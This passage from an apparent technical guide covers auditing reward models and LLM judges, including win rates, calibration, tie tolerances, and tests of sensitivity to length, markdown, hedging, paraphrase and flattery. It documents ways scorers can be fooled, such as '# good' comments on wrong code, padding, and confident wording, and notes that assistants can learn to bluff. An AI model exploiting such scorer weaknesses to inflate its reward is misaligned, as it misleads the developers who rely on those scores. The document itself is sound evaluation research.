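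The new version can win most comparisons and still have a negative average margin. If it wins 1,160 comparisons by an average of 0.5 and loses 840 by an average of 1.0, its win rate is 58% but its average margin is (580 − 840) / 2,000 = −0.13. This may mean that the new version is usually a little better and occasionally much worse, which an audit ought to mention. It may also mean that the reward model spreads its scores more widely on some prompts. One margin of 18 counts as much in the average as 36 margins of 0.5, so the auditor should read the cases with the largest margins before interpreting the average.

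The auditor can use a bootstrap that resamples prompts to put an interval around either figure. A script draws 2,000 prompts at random from the original 2,000, allowing repeats, and keeps both responses with each. It recalculates the win rate, repeats the draw and calculation at least 1,000 times, and reports the range left after removing the lowest and highest 2.5% of results. For a 58% win rate, the interval is about 55.8% to 60.2%.

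Resampling individual verdicts makes the margin of error too small if prompts have several response pairs and verdicts on the same prompt are correlated. Suppose the 2,000 verdicts come from 400 prompts with five pairs each, and verdicts on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5. The variance is then 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 times as large as for independent verdicts, and the margin of error is 3.7 points instead of 2.2. The script should therefore resample whole prompts, or whole groups of prompts if many come from one template or conversation. These intervals account only for uncertainty from the choice of prompts. The scorer's own errors need a separate correction, using human labels.

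When an auditor tests a scorer against human labels, mixing prompts can also make the scorer look better than it is. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) used GPT-5 to grade four responses to each of 5,000 prompts and compared the grades with reference scores. The correlation was 0.47 over all the responses but only 0.27 within prompts. The grades matched the reference scores fairly well on which prompts had good answers, but much less well on which answer to a given prompt was best. An audit comparing two versions depends on the second kind of agreement, so it should measure the correlation within prompts.

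### When a pass mark can be defended

In an audit, a regulator may want to know what share of answers were acceptable. Margins can't show this, because a version can win 58% of comparisons even when both versions are poor. Measuring that share requires a pass mark, which in turn requires a way to put scores for different prompts on a common scale.

Training on ratings in principle ties scores to the rating scale, because the squared-error loss penalises an offset, meaning a constant added to every score for a prompt. Averaged over several responses to one prompt, the loss equals the variance of the errors plus the squared difference between the mean score and the mean rating. Only the second term depends on the offset.

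Modrzejewski and Radzikowski isolated this second part. They trained small Qwen3 models with the correct mean ratings, with the means shuffled between prompts, and without any means. They then used each model to select the top 30% of responses across prompts. At 1.7 billion parameters, the model trained with correct means chose responses that people had rated 0.118 points higher than those chosen by the model trained without means. But the model trained without means ranked responses to the same prompt slightly more accurately (76.1% against 75.3%). A high score on a benchmark that compares responses within prompts therefore isn't evidence that a pass mark will work.

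Training a reward model on ratings does not guarantee that its raw scores are comparable across datasets. Three of the six models with large offsets on HelpSteer2 had been trained on ratings. For five of the six, a threshold that kept 30% of responses in one half of the original HelpSteer data kept 26 to 35% in the other half, but 46 to 60% in HelpSteer2. Some of the increase may reflect better responses, but the raw threshold gives no way to tell. An auditor who used the same threshold on both datasets could report twice the pass rate for HelpSteer2.

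Developers could also put scores for different prompts on a common scale by collecting comparisons across prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) finds no theoretical reason to restrict comparisons to a single prompt. It proves that, given enough comparisons and a sufficiently smooth true reward, a network trained with the Bradley–Terry loss recovers that reward up to one additive constant. Such a guarantee depends on which pairs are in the training data, because if they are all same-prompt pairs, the learned reward could still be off by a different constant for each prompt.

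Sun and colleagues recommend cross-prompt comparisons mainly because they are easier to label. Two answers sampled from one model to the same prompt are often about equally good, and annotators make more mistakes on close pairs. Answers to different prompts tend to differ more in quality. In Sun and colleagues' mathematical example, doubling the spread in quality between responses raises the share of correct labels from 67.5% to 77.8%. In their experiments with six base models and two datasets, cross-prompt comparisons produced better reward models, especially when the same-prompt responses were alike.

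These results don't show that the offsets became meaningful. Other reward models supplied the labels, so a preference between answers to two different prompts could have reproduced the labelling model's offsets. The test was best-of-500 selection within each prompt, which no offset can affect. Human annotators would also have to decide whether a good poem is better than a fair tax answer, and the experiments don't show how consistently they could do so.

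For an audit, the more practical option is to fit the pass mark on labelled responses from the batch.

### Fitting a calibration curve

People first mark a random sample of responses as acceptable or not. The auditor then fits a curve that converts a score into a probability of being acceptable. Roitman describes two standard methods. Platt scaling uses a sigmoid with two fitted numbers:

P(acceptable) = sigmoid(a × score + b)

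With a = 0.8 and b = −1.0, the sky answer's score of 2.3 becomes sigmoid(0.84), or 70%. A score of 1.25 gives 50%, and a score of 4.0 gives 90%. An auditor who wants nine in ten borderline passes to be acceptable would set the threshold at 4.0. The other method, isotonic regression, fits a step-shaped curve that never falls as the score rises. It can fit more complicated patterns but needs more labels.

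A single curve is unreliable if offsets differ by subject, and Roitman warns that the same score can correspond to different quality for a coding question and a creative writing prompt. With Platt scaling, fitting a separate b for each type of prompt partly fixes this. If scores for one type are all 8 points too low, raising b by 8a for that type corrects them exactly, because a × (score + 8) + b = a × score + (b + 8a). This method requires labels for each type and doesn't correct variation within a type.

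The auditor checks the curve on labelled responses that were not used to fit it. A reliability diagram groups these responses into bins by predicted probability and shows the share of each bin that was acceptable. Each bin needs plenty of labels. Roitman suggests 50 to 200 labels for recalibrating a decision model in a new domain, but splitting 200 labels into ten bins leaves 20 in each, with a margin of error of about 22 percentage points when half are acceptable. Four or five bins are more realistic with 200 labels. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), does not require bins.

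Once the auditor has a good curve for converting scores to probabilities, averaging those probabilities estimates the share of acceptable responses better than counting how many pass a threshold. If every response had a 60% chance of being acceptable, a 50% threshold would pass them all, while the average would correctly give 60%.

The same method works for margins, which have no prompt offset. *WildReward* (2026), which trained a reward model on users' reactions in real conversations, fitted Platt scaling to the margins on half of a benchmark and tested it on the other half, where predicted confidence and accuracy differed by an average of 2.76 percentage points across the bins. If the order of the two responses is arbitrary, b should be fixed at zero so that their probabilities of winning add up to 1.

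This curve also shows how a scorer's win rate differs from the rate at which people would prefer the new version. Suppose the fitted a is 0.6, so a margin of 1 means a 65% preference instead of the 73% given by the uncorrected formula. If all 1,160 wins and 840 losses have margins of that size, people would be expected to prefer the new version 0.58 × 65% + 0.42 × 35%, or about 52%, of the time. The win rate is 58% because it counts each narrow win as a full win.

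### Different scores for equally good answers

Many prompts have several equally good answers, and a scalar model almost always ranks them anyway. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, call this oversensitivity. One of their prompts asks for a winner at Wimbledon 2019. An older Skywork reward model gave these scores:

| Answer | Won a title in 2019? | Score |
|---|---|---|
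| Novak Djokovic | Yes, men's singles | −1.3 |
| Barbora Strýcová | Yes, women's doubles | −1.7 |
| Hsieh Su-wei | Yes, women's doubles | −8.2 |
| Juan Sebastián Cabal | Yes, men's doubles | −15.4 |
| Jack Sock | No | −18.8 |
| Robert Farah | Yes, men's doubles | −19.3 |
| Martina Hingis | No | −21.9 |

Farah's correct answer scores below Sock's wrong one. Djokovic scores 18 points above Farah, although both answers satisfy the request equally well. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap implies odds of about 66 million to one that annotators would prefer the Djokovic answer.

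Viswanathan and colleagues measure two abilities of a reward model separately. Both measures use a tolerance ε, the largest score difference that still counts as a tie. Discriminative ability is the probability that a better response scores more than ε higher than a worse one. Specificity is the probability that two equally good responses score within ε of each other. Most benchmarks measure only discriminative ability, because every item in them has a right and a wrong response.

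A larger tolerance improves specificity and harms discriminative ability. Viswanathan and colleagues work out the trade-off for a simple case with two levels of quality, good and bad, whose average scores are one unit apart. Each score also contains a random error spread evenly between −½ and +½, which is just small enough that no bad response ever outscores a good one. For ε between 0 and 1,

discriminative ability = 1 − ε²/2

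specificity = ε(2 − ε) = 2ε − ε²

average of the two = ½ + ε − ¾ε²

With a tolerance of zero, discriminative ability is perfect and specificity is zero, so the average is ½. The average peaks where its slope, 1 − (3/2)ε, is zero, which gives ε = 2/3, discriminative ability of 7/9, specificity of 8/9 and an average of 5/6. No other tolerance can raise the average further on raw scores, because two good responses can score almost a full unit apart while a good and a bad response can score almost the same.

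A threshold halfway between the two levels achieves a perfect 1 on both measures because it separates every good response from every bad one, however far apart the scores within a group are. But the auditor would have to know where the threshold lies for each prompt, and Farah and Sock show that real errors do overlap.

Viswanathan and colleagues estimate the groups with Monte Carlo dropout. They score each response four times, randomly switching off about 2% of the network's internal values each time. The spread of the four scores indicates how uncertain the model is. They use this spread to calculate the probability that two scores differ by less than a chosen amount, then cluster the responses so that every pair within a cluster is probably equivalent. Each cluster gets a whole-number grade.

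They tested this on the Ties domain of RewardBench 2, treating all correct answers to a prompt as equally good and all wrong answers as equally bad. The tolerance for each prompt was 10% of the spread of its scores. The figures are percentages.

| Reward model | Discriminative ability, raw | Clustered | Specificity, raw | Clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2 | 97.4 | 42.4 | 52.5 |
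| Skywork V2 | 98.1 | 96.0 | 45.2 | 50.4 |
| GRM | 97.0 | 82.6 | 41.4 | 78.5 |
| ArmoRM | 93.3 | 85.4 | 35.4 | 56.0 |

Even the best raw scores separated the answers in more than half of the equally good pairs. Clustering improved specificity for every model, but only slightly for the newer Skywork model. That model also did worse on a stricter test after clustering, as the share of prompts on which it scored every correct answer above every wrong one fell from 88.2% to 67.7%.

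The method has practical drawbacks for an audit. It takes several passes per response, its settings came from only 13 handwritten prompts, and dropout brings back the randomness that a scalar model avoids, unless the auditor fixes the seed. With two responses per prompt, clustering just decides whether each pair is a tie, which a tolerance fitted on labelled pairs does more simply.

Some decision about ties is necessary because a scorer doesn't break real ties at random. It may give higher scores to responses with famous names or a familiar format. Suppose two versions are equally good on 60% of prompts, and each is better on half of the rest. If the scorer rates the new version higher in 70% of the real ties because of its style, the new version's win rate is 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 50% = 62%, although neither version is better overall.

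### What a tolerance does to the win rate

With a tolerance of ε, the script counts a win only if the new version leads by more than ε. The table shows illustrative counts for three tolerances applied to the same 2,000 margins.

| Tolerance | Wins | Ties | Losses | Wins as a share of all | Ties as half a win | Ties left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,160 | 0 | 840 | 58.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% |
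| 0.5 | 700 | 820 | 480 | 35.0% | 55.5% | 59.3% |
| 1.0 | 380 | 1,380 | 240 | 19.0% | 53.5% | 61.3% |

Counting ties as half a win pulls the rate towards 50% as the tolerance grows. Leaving ties out raises the rate in this example, because the new version wins a larger share of the comparisons with wide margins. A developer could choose to report 61.3% and a critic 53.5%, and both figures would be correctly calculated. Auditors should therefore report wins, ties and losses separately, and set the tolerance before anyone sees the results.

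Human labels can supply the tolerance if annotators may answer "about equal". *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) describes how to fit cut-off points to an already trained reward model, so that each range of margins corresponds to a strength of preference and the middle range to a tie. Choosing the cut-offs that made the human labels most probable worked better than basing them on fixed percentages of the margins. The tolerance should be at least as large as the changes in margin that rounding caused in the acceptance test, even if the fitted value is smaller.

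A single tolerance still treats all prompts alike. A tolerance of 0.5 is large relative to the sky answers' margin of 1.0 but makes no difference to the Wimbledon pair, which has a margin of 18. The labelled sample should contain enough answers of each common type, such as short factual answers and long explanations, to show whether one tolerance suits them all.

### Coarse grades from judges

A generative judge that grades responses one at a time has the opposite problem of producing too many ties. In Landesberg's test, GPT-5 could give any whole-number grade from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values. It gave both responses the same grade in 67% of same-prompt pairs, while the reference scores tied in 16%. When GPT-5 did grade the two responses differently, it agreed with the reference 67.6% of the time. Counting each tie as half right lowers agreement to 55.2%.

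In most of these ties, the judge did prefer one response when asked to compare the two directly. Landesberg had GPT-5 grade the responses in 7,000 pairs separately and also compare them side by side. With side-by-side comparison, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and agreement, with ties counted as half, rose from 60.5% to 80.6%. The set included 500 deliberately easy pairs, which raised both agreement figures. Equal grades are therefore weak evidence that two answers are equally good, so an auditor using a judge to compare versions should ask for pairwise verdicts.

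Averaging repeated grades reduces ties but does not eliminate them. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski averaged ten grades from 0 to 4 for each response, and the two Claude judges they tested still gave equal scores to 27% and 36% of pairs of responses to the same prompt.

Although a rubric gives a grade of 8 out of 10 a meaning that a raw score of 2.3 lacks, a pass mark based on grades may still be unreliable across prompts. On HelpSteer2, 46 and 50% of the variation in the Claude judges' grades lay between prompts, which is within the range for the scalar models and far above the human ratings' share of about zero. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models were stricter than human raters, grading items lower and tending to avoid the top levels. Unstated conventions among the raters may partly explain this, but the data could not separate the possible causes.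 Decision models can have a different bias. Roitman cites findings that they overuse the middle grade of a five-point scale by 8 to 15% and underuse the extremes.

A judge's pass mark therefore needs the same check against human labels as a scalar model's, and that check is valid only for the rubric used. If 30% of responses have a grade of exactly 7, and a small change in the rubric's wording lowers a third of them to 6, the pass rate at 7 falls by ten percentage points even though the responses are the same. An auditor who revises the rubric partway through has to regrade the earlier responses and refit the pass mark.

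## Testing whether wording, length or format drives the score

Rewording a response can change its score from either kind of scorer, even if the meaning stays the same. If one version of an assistant writes longer answers or uses more bold text, part of its win rate may come from style, and the auditor needs to know how much.

### Changing one feature at a time

The auditor takes a sample of pairs, edits one surface feature without changing the meaning, rescores the edited text and compares the two scores. If the sky answer scores 2.3 in plain text and 2.7 with "Rayleigh scattering" in bold, the bold type added 0.4.

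Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, call this difference the format-induced score gap:

gap(x) = r(x, Markdown version) − r(x, plain version)

Researchers built pairs of answers that differed only in Markdown, the simple markup that assistants use for bold text, headings and lists. They had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 Markdown answers and then delete only the markup. They used a script to confirm that no markup remained in the plain versions, and read 50 pairs to check that the content was the same. An auditor already has the responses, so they can make the plain versions with a script that strips the markup.

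Simple counts show which features are worth testing. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and the double asterisks that mark bold text. A feature with similar counts in both versions is unlikely to explain much of the win rate.

The auditor should report both the mean shift in score and the number of preferences that flip in each direction. Suppose the auditor strips the markup from the new version's answers in 1,000 pairs. The mean score falls by 0.2, 90 wins become losses and 20 losses become wins, so the win rate drops by seven points. The mean shift alone could miss such flips. If bold text raised half of the scores by 0.5 and lowered the other half by 0.5, removing it would leave the mean unchanged but might flip many preferences. The auditor should also compare the flips with those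 from rerunning the scorer on unedited text, because a judge can produce many flips on a rerun.

At the speed estimated earlier, an 8B model could rescore all 4,000 responses under eight different edits in about half an hour.

### Brittleness in both kinds of scorer

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 edits to the original RewardBench and tested seven scalar models and three generative ones, all near the top of that benchmark in late 2024. Most edits changed both responses in the same way. Adding quotation marks to both responses, for example, might reasonably lower both scores, but it shouldn't change which one scores higher.

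The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after some of the edits for two Skywork models, a scalar model with 8 billion parameters and a judge with 70 billion.

| Edit | Scalar model, 8B | Judge, 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks around the prompt and responses | 91 → 92 | 95 → 95 |
| Typing errors (neighbouring keys) | 91 → 87 | 92 → 90 |
| Machine paraphrase of the prompt and responses | 91 → 75 | 92 → 82 |
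| Lookalike letters from other alphabets | 90 → 59 | 92 → 59 |
| Swapped answer formats in maths | 95 → 73 | 97 → 83 |
| "# bad" after each line of the right program, "# good" after each line of the wrong one | 93 → 22 | 99 → 42 |

The maths result depended partly on formatting. In RewardBench, every correct maths answer ends in a typeset box and every incorrect one follows the heading "# Answer". When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, the scalar model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%. The effect varied a lot between models. One scalar model, InternLM2-20B, scored as well after the swap as before, which is a good reason to test the particular scorer instead of assuming it has the same weakness.

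The judges also lost accuracy. An 8B judge from Skywork fell from 95% to 80% on the swapped formats and from 97% to 21% on the labelled programs, much like the scalar model of the same size. After 18 of the 28 edits, the scalar model with the highest original accuracy was no longer the best of the seven.

Some of the damage from paraphrasing may be legitimate, since a language model wrote the paraphrases and may have changed the meaning in places. That explanation doesn't apply to the answer formats. Some edits also changed the raw scores a great deal but barely affected the rankings. A pass mark is therefore more sensitive to changes in style than a win rate, because a shift that is the same for every response cancels out when responses are compared.

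### Training for stable scores, and the price

Wu and colleagues tried to fix the problem by training a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. For a response y with a human rating s and a paraphrase ỹ, the loss is

loss = (r(x, y) − s)² + α × (r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²

The first term is the usual squared error. The second penalises any difference between the two scores, and α, set to 10, controls the strength of that penalty. The table compares this model with one trained in the standard way, again in per cent.

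| RewardBench category | Original text, standard | Original text, new loss | Edited text, standard | Edited text, new loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 90.5 | 78.3 | 82.6 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 | 66.4 | 54.1 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 78.9 | 75.3 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 84.9 | 65.9 | 69.1 |

On Chat Hard, a set of difficult conversations, the drop in accuracy shrank from 16.6 points to 8.7, but 4.2 points of that improvement came from lower accuracy on the original text and only 3.6 from higher accuracy on the edited text. On Safety, the new model was less accurate on both the original and the edited text. The size of the drop is therefore a poor basis for choosing a scorer, and accuracy on edited text is a better one.

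The method did generalise beyond paraphrases, though. On Chat Hard, it roughly halved the average fall under the other edits, from 17.1 points to 8.9, but barely reduced the fall under paraphrases, from 6.6 points to 6.4.

Another approach is to train on pairs labelled as ties. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) attach two answers to an unrelated question and train the model to treat neither as better. The model thus learns not to reward any remaining difference between them, such as length or tone. They also add pairs in which a language model has improved or damaged one real quality, such as factual accuracy. Their models did better on reWordBench and also gained up to 5.4% in average accuracy on RewardBench, so making a reward model more stable doesn't always make it less accurate.

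### When the question is missing or wrong

A correctness score should credit a solution only for answering the question the user asked. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, using four models trained to estimate whether a maths solution is right. They deleted the question, replaced it with another or randomly changed its numbers. In separate tests, they deleted parts of the solution.

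Changing the numbers affected the scores most, especially on school-level problems. Swapping the question had less effect, and deleting it had the least. Among the deletions, removing all the working except the final answer had the largest effect.

They also used the models to pick the best of several solutions. The figures are the average percentage of correct answers over four sets of maths problems.

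| Reward model | No selection | Question intact | Question deleted | Wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 7B, best of 16 | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
| Llama-based, 8B, best of 8 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |

Xu and colleagues' results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that reward models check whether a solution is internally consistent, not whether it follows from the problem. When the question is deleted, a model can still infer most of it, because a worked solution usually repeats the important parts. When the question was replaced with the wrong one, selecting solutions by score was almost useless, so the models do compare question and solution. Deleting the question also affected the rankings, and on one set of problems the rank correlation between scores with and without it was only about 0.6.

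The result about missing working is more worrying for an auditor. If the new version of a tutoring assistant gives correct answers with fewer steps, a scorer like these may mark it differently just because it shows fewer steps. The auditor can check for this by deleting the steps from a few hundred correct solutions and rescoring them. Where an answer key exists, a program that compares final answers with the key avoids the problem. The scorers tested were specialised maths models from 2024, so a general reward model may behave differently, but its training doesn't guarantee that.

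### Length and formatting

According to *Patterning in Practice*, RM-Bench is designed to separate style from substance by presenting each correct and incorrect response in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown. Its Easy pairs match a correct answer with a plainer incorrect one, and its Hard pairs match a correct answer with a more elaborate incorrect one. A scorer that does well on Easy and badly on Hard is rewarding style. An auditor can build the same kinds of pairs from the batch by having a language model rewrite some of the responses.

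In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested five scalar models on the Hard pairs. Accuracy ranged from 44.6 to 60.0%, where guessing would give 50%. They also collected real human votes in which the voter rejected the response that style favored. The five models agreed with these voters only 20 to 51% of the time. This set contains only such conflicts, so error rates on an ordinary batch would be much lower.

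A very small amount of mislabelled data can teach a reward model to favour formatting. The training data in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) included 0.7% of pairs in which a bold response was wrongly labelled as better than an otherwise identical plain one, and 1.4% in which a response with a list was. The Bradley–Terry model trained on this data favoured bold text 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time.

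People share some of reward models' preference for formatting. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analysed 137,113 votes on 116 models from Compar:IA, a French site where users compare two anonymous answers. After adjustment for the models and for other formatting, a response with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 19% higher odds of winning, enough to raise a 50% chance to 54%. Some reward for formatting is therefore accurate if an audit is meant to predict which answer users would pick, but any such reward is an error if the audit is meant to identify the correct answer.

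Length can raise or lower the score. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) took correct and incorrect solutions to school maths problems, each around 175 words long, and used a language model to expand the correct ones to about 480 words. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one.

| Reward model | Correct solution at normal length | Correct solution expanded |
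|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |
| Allen AI, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |

The oldest model rewarded padding. The newer ones penalised it, sometimes enough to score a wrong answer above a right one, probably because their developers had overcorrected for the older bias. A small model wrote the padded versions, so some may also have been worse explanations.

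Differences in the tasks and in most of the models may explain why these results look inconsistent with the low scores that Liu and colleagues found, where elaborate answers won too often. A bias measured on maths is weak evidence of its size, or even its direction, on open-ended chat, so the auditor has to measure it on the prompts in the audit.

A correlation between length and score doesn't show whether length drives the score, because some questions need longer answers and the prompt offset also distorts the correlation. Across all the responses in RewardBench 2, the Llama-based Skywork model's scores rose with length (a rank correlation of 0.27), even though padding a correct maths solution lowered its score. In another test by Fein and colleagues, the average size of the correlation for five models was 0.32 when they pooled responses from all prompts and 0.10 when they compared responses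 to the same prompt. The same-prompt figure is the relevant one for comparing two versions.

### Confidence and agreement

Reward models also tend to give lower scores to answers that express uncertainty. Fein and colleagues added the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers and compared them with incorrect answers that had no hedge. Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 points across the five models, and by 27.1 for the Llama-based Skywork model. Hedging lowered the scores of wrong answers too. On school maths, the Skywork model scored the hedged version of a wrong answer above the unhedged version only 0.7% of the time.

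An assistant that learns to admit uncertainty could therefore score lower in an audit than one that bluffs. If the new version hedges more than the old one, the auditor should remove the hedges from a sample of the new version's answers, rescore them, and count how many losses become wins.

Flattery is harder to test for because it depends on the prompt as well as the response. Fein and colleagues took questions where the reward model had ranked the right answer first and added a wrong suggestion to the user's message ("I think the answer is ..."). The five models then favoured the user's wrong answer 24 to 63% of the time. The rate was 31% for Skywork's Llama-based model and 58% for Allen AI's, so the base model doesn't determine how often this happens.

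### Editing the fault out of the scorer

Because the score is a weighted sum of the hidden state h, researchers can sometimes remove a bias without retraining. Fein and colleagues average the hidden states of long answers, subtract the average for short ones and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction p that represents length. The edited model scores

h′ = h − (p · h) p

instead of h, which removes whatever part of the hidden state points along p. For the Allen AI model, accuracy with expanded correct solutions rose from 56.2 to 75.5%, and accuracy at normal length hardly changed. The same method reduced the penalty for hedging to between −3.6 and 1.8 points. It failed for flattery, where removing the direction that favoured wrong suggestions often removed useful agreement with right ones.

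Liu and colleagues edit the weights w instead, choosing the corrections for each new batch from the responses and scores alone. Average agreement with the human votes where style and preference conflict rose by 18 points, but only to about 51%. Sun and colleagues suppress features linked to Markdown inside the model, which added an average of 7.3 points across six models on RM-Bench's Hard pairs.

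An auditor who uses any of these edits has made a new scorer. The auditor has to check the new scorer's accuracy separately on labelled pairs and publish the edit so that others can reproduce the scores.

### Faults in the judge's instructions

A judge is also sensitive to the order in which its instructions present the responses, as described earlier, and to the layout of the rubric. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) had five judges grade the same responses from 1 to 5 and changed only the form of the instructions. These are GPT-4o's results on 2,780 responses.

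| Change to the instructions | Grades that changed | Average change in grade |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric runs from 5 down to 1 instead of 1 up to 5 | 23.6% | 0.29 |
| Rubric levels in random order | 22.6% | 0.27 |
| Letters A to E instead of numbers | 18.2% | 0.21 |
| Roman numerals instead of numbers | 16.5% | 0.19 |
| An added reference answer with a score of 5 | 45.5% | 0.56 |

For the much smaller Qwen3-8B, reversing the rubric changed 46.2% of grades. Some of these changes may be noise between runs, which Yagubyan found even at temperature zero. A reference answer can make grades more accurate, so the changes in the last row aren't purely a fault. But an essay's grade shouldn't depend on whether the scale uses Roman numerals.

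Most tests look for known biases, but *BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for new ones. A larger "teacher" model rewrites incorrect responses to include a known bias, starting from a list of seven. The judge under test compares them with the correct responses and explains its choices. The teacher uses the explanations for the judge's mistakes to propose new biases, such as a preference for novel information. To confirm each one, BiasScope adds the bias to the incorrect responses in JudgeBench and checks whether the judge makes more errors.

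Lai and colleagues' search confirmed between 14 and 48 biases for each of seven small judges, and these raised the error rate by 6.9 points on average. The count is probably too high, because they accepted any increase in errors, however small, and some increases would occur by chance. But on JudgeBench-Pro, the harder benchmark they built with the method, four of the five stronger judges did no better than guessing.

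By design, a scalar model that scores each response alone isn't affected by response order or rubric layout. But it still has faults that come from the text, including sensitivity to paraphrase, answer format, length, markup, confident wording and agreement with the user. It can also be sensitive to the order of items within the text. When Fein and colleagues listed four possible answers in a maths prompt, the Llama-based Skywork model's accuracy differed by 24.3 points depending on whether the correct answer came first or last.

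An automated search would also be harder to run on a scalar model, which gives no explanations for a teacher to read. The teacher could still propose biases from the mistakes alone, and the confirmation step would work unchanged. (Judges also tend to favour their own text, which belongs with the later discussion of related models. The next section applies the same kind of edit to dialect and identity.)

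### Estimating the lead at equal length

Suppose the new version in the example audit writes about 110 more words per answer than the old one. It won 1,160 of the 2,000 comparisons, or 58%. The auditor sorts the pairs by the difference in length.

| New answer compared with old | Average difference in words | Pairs | Wins for new version | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50 words shorter | −100 | 200 | 92 | 46.0% |
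| Within 50 words | 0 | 500 | 255 | 51.0% |
| 51 to 200 words longer | +125 | 800 | 476 | 59.5% |
| More than 200 words longer | +275 | 500 | 337 | 67.4% |

Where the answers are about equally long, the new version wins 51% of the time, with a margin of error of 4.4 points. A logistic regression makes use of the other pairs as well:

P(new version wins) = sigmoid(a + b × d)

Here d is the difference in length, in hundreds of words. The best fit is about a = 0.05 and b = 0.25, so the new version's estimated win rate at equal length (d = 0) is sigmoid(0.05). This is again 51%, now with a margin of error of about 3 points, so adjusting for length removes most of the new version's lead.

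This doesn't prove that the lead was false, because the adjustment removes credit for everything that goes with length. If the new version's answers are longer because they include a necessary warning or a previously missing step, they lose credit for that too. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that subtracting a fitted length term removes an association, not the causal effect of length. The fitted slope also depends on the responses used to estimate it, so an auditor can't reuse one from a published benchmark.

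Human labels can in principle separate the deserved part of the length effect from bias. Suppose people compare some of the same pairs, and their choices give a length slope of 0.15, compared with the scorer's 0.25. Keeping only the part of the effect that people share gives sigmoid(0.05 + 0.15 × 1.09), or about 55%. But with 300 labelled pairs, the human slope would have a margin of error of about 0.19, so the adjusted figure could be anywhere from 50 to 60%. A useful estimate would take thousands of labels.

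Shortening the answers is a more direct test. A language model cuts the new version's answers to the length of the old ones, people check a sample for missing content, and the scorer compares the two versions again. If the win rate stays near 58%, length was not responsible. If it falls to 51% and nothing important is missing, length accounted for most of the new version's advantage.

The regression also assumes that length has the same effect on every prompt. The maths results make this doubtful, so the auditor should fit separate slopes for the main types of prompt. The regression needs enough pairs of similar length too, because if the new version's answers were always 200 words longer, an estimate at equal length would be guesswork.

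Longer answers usually contain more markup, so the length coefficient in the regression includes the effects of both. In *What Wins a Vote?*, the estimated effect of lists on the odds of winning fell from 16.8% to 6.6% once the analysis included other formatting features. Adding counts of bold text, lists and hedging phrases to the regression helps, though the effects of closely related features remain hard to separate. The adjustment may also matter less than it seems for a ranking of many systems. The ratings of the 116 models with and without controls for formatting had a correlation of 0.985, although some models moved.

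Scores need particular care when the assistant was trained with a length penalty. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small model against the Llama-based Skywork reward model with a penalty for each token. The answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident, and accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell. Training without the penalty had neither side effect. An audit that adjusted only for length would miss these side effects, and a scorer that rewards confident wording might rank such a model higher.

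## Testing for bias in values and in the treatment of groups

A scorer that rewards length or confident wording may also reward particular values, or give lower scores to conversations with certain groups of people. This matters most in a fairness audit, which tests whether an assistant serves different groups equally well. In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026), a language model receives each request for advice under eight identities, which combine younger or older, male or female, and US-born or immigrant. If a reward model grades the advice and one identity gets lower scores, the assistant may be giving that group worse advice, or the reward model may be giving the same advice lower scores for that group.

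### Scoring every one-word answer

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) looked for values in single-token answers. They had ten open reward models each score every token in its vocabulary as a reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", a method they call exhaustive token search. The models had 2 to 27 billion parameters, and nine of them came from the top twenty on RewardBench.

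Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens and Gemma 2's has about 256,000. By the earlier estimate, an 8B model can score 128,000 single-token answers in about three minutes, whereas a judge would have to write a verdict for each one. The prompt offset does not affect the ranking because every answer follows the same prompt.

The models disagreed a great deal. One developer's Gemma-based model scored variants of "love", "wonder" and "hope" highest, and gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words for violence. The same developer's Llama-based model scored "freedom" highest, with high scores for "opportunity" and "discovery", and gave its lowest scores mostly to fragments of programming code.

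To compare reward models with people, Christian and colleagues used data from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two things they rank higher. Its 12,515 users had made 1.8 million comparisons between about 7,500 items. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Ignoring ties, two rankings put a random pair in the same order (1 + τ)/2 of the time. The average τ between a reward model and the website's users was 0.29, which means they agreed on about 65% of pairs. Between two reward models it was 0.55, or about 78% of pairs. The top-ranked item was "Unconditional love" for five models and "Sports bra" for one.

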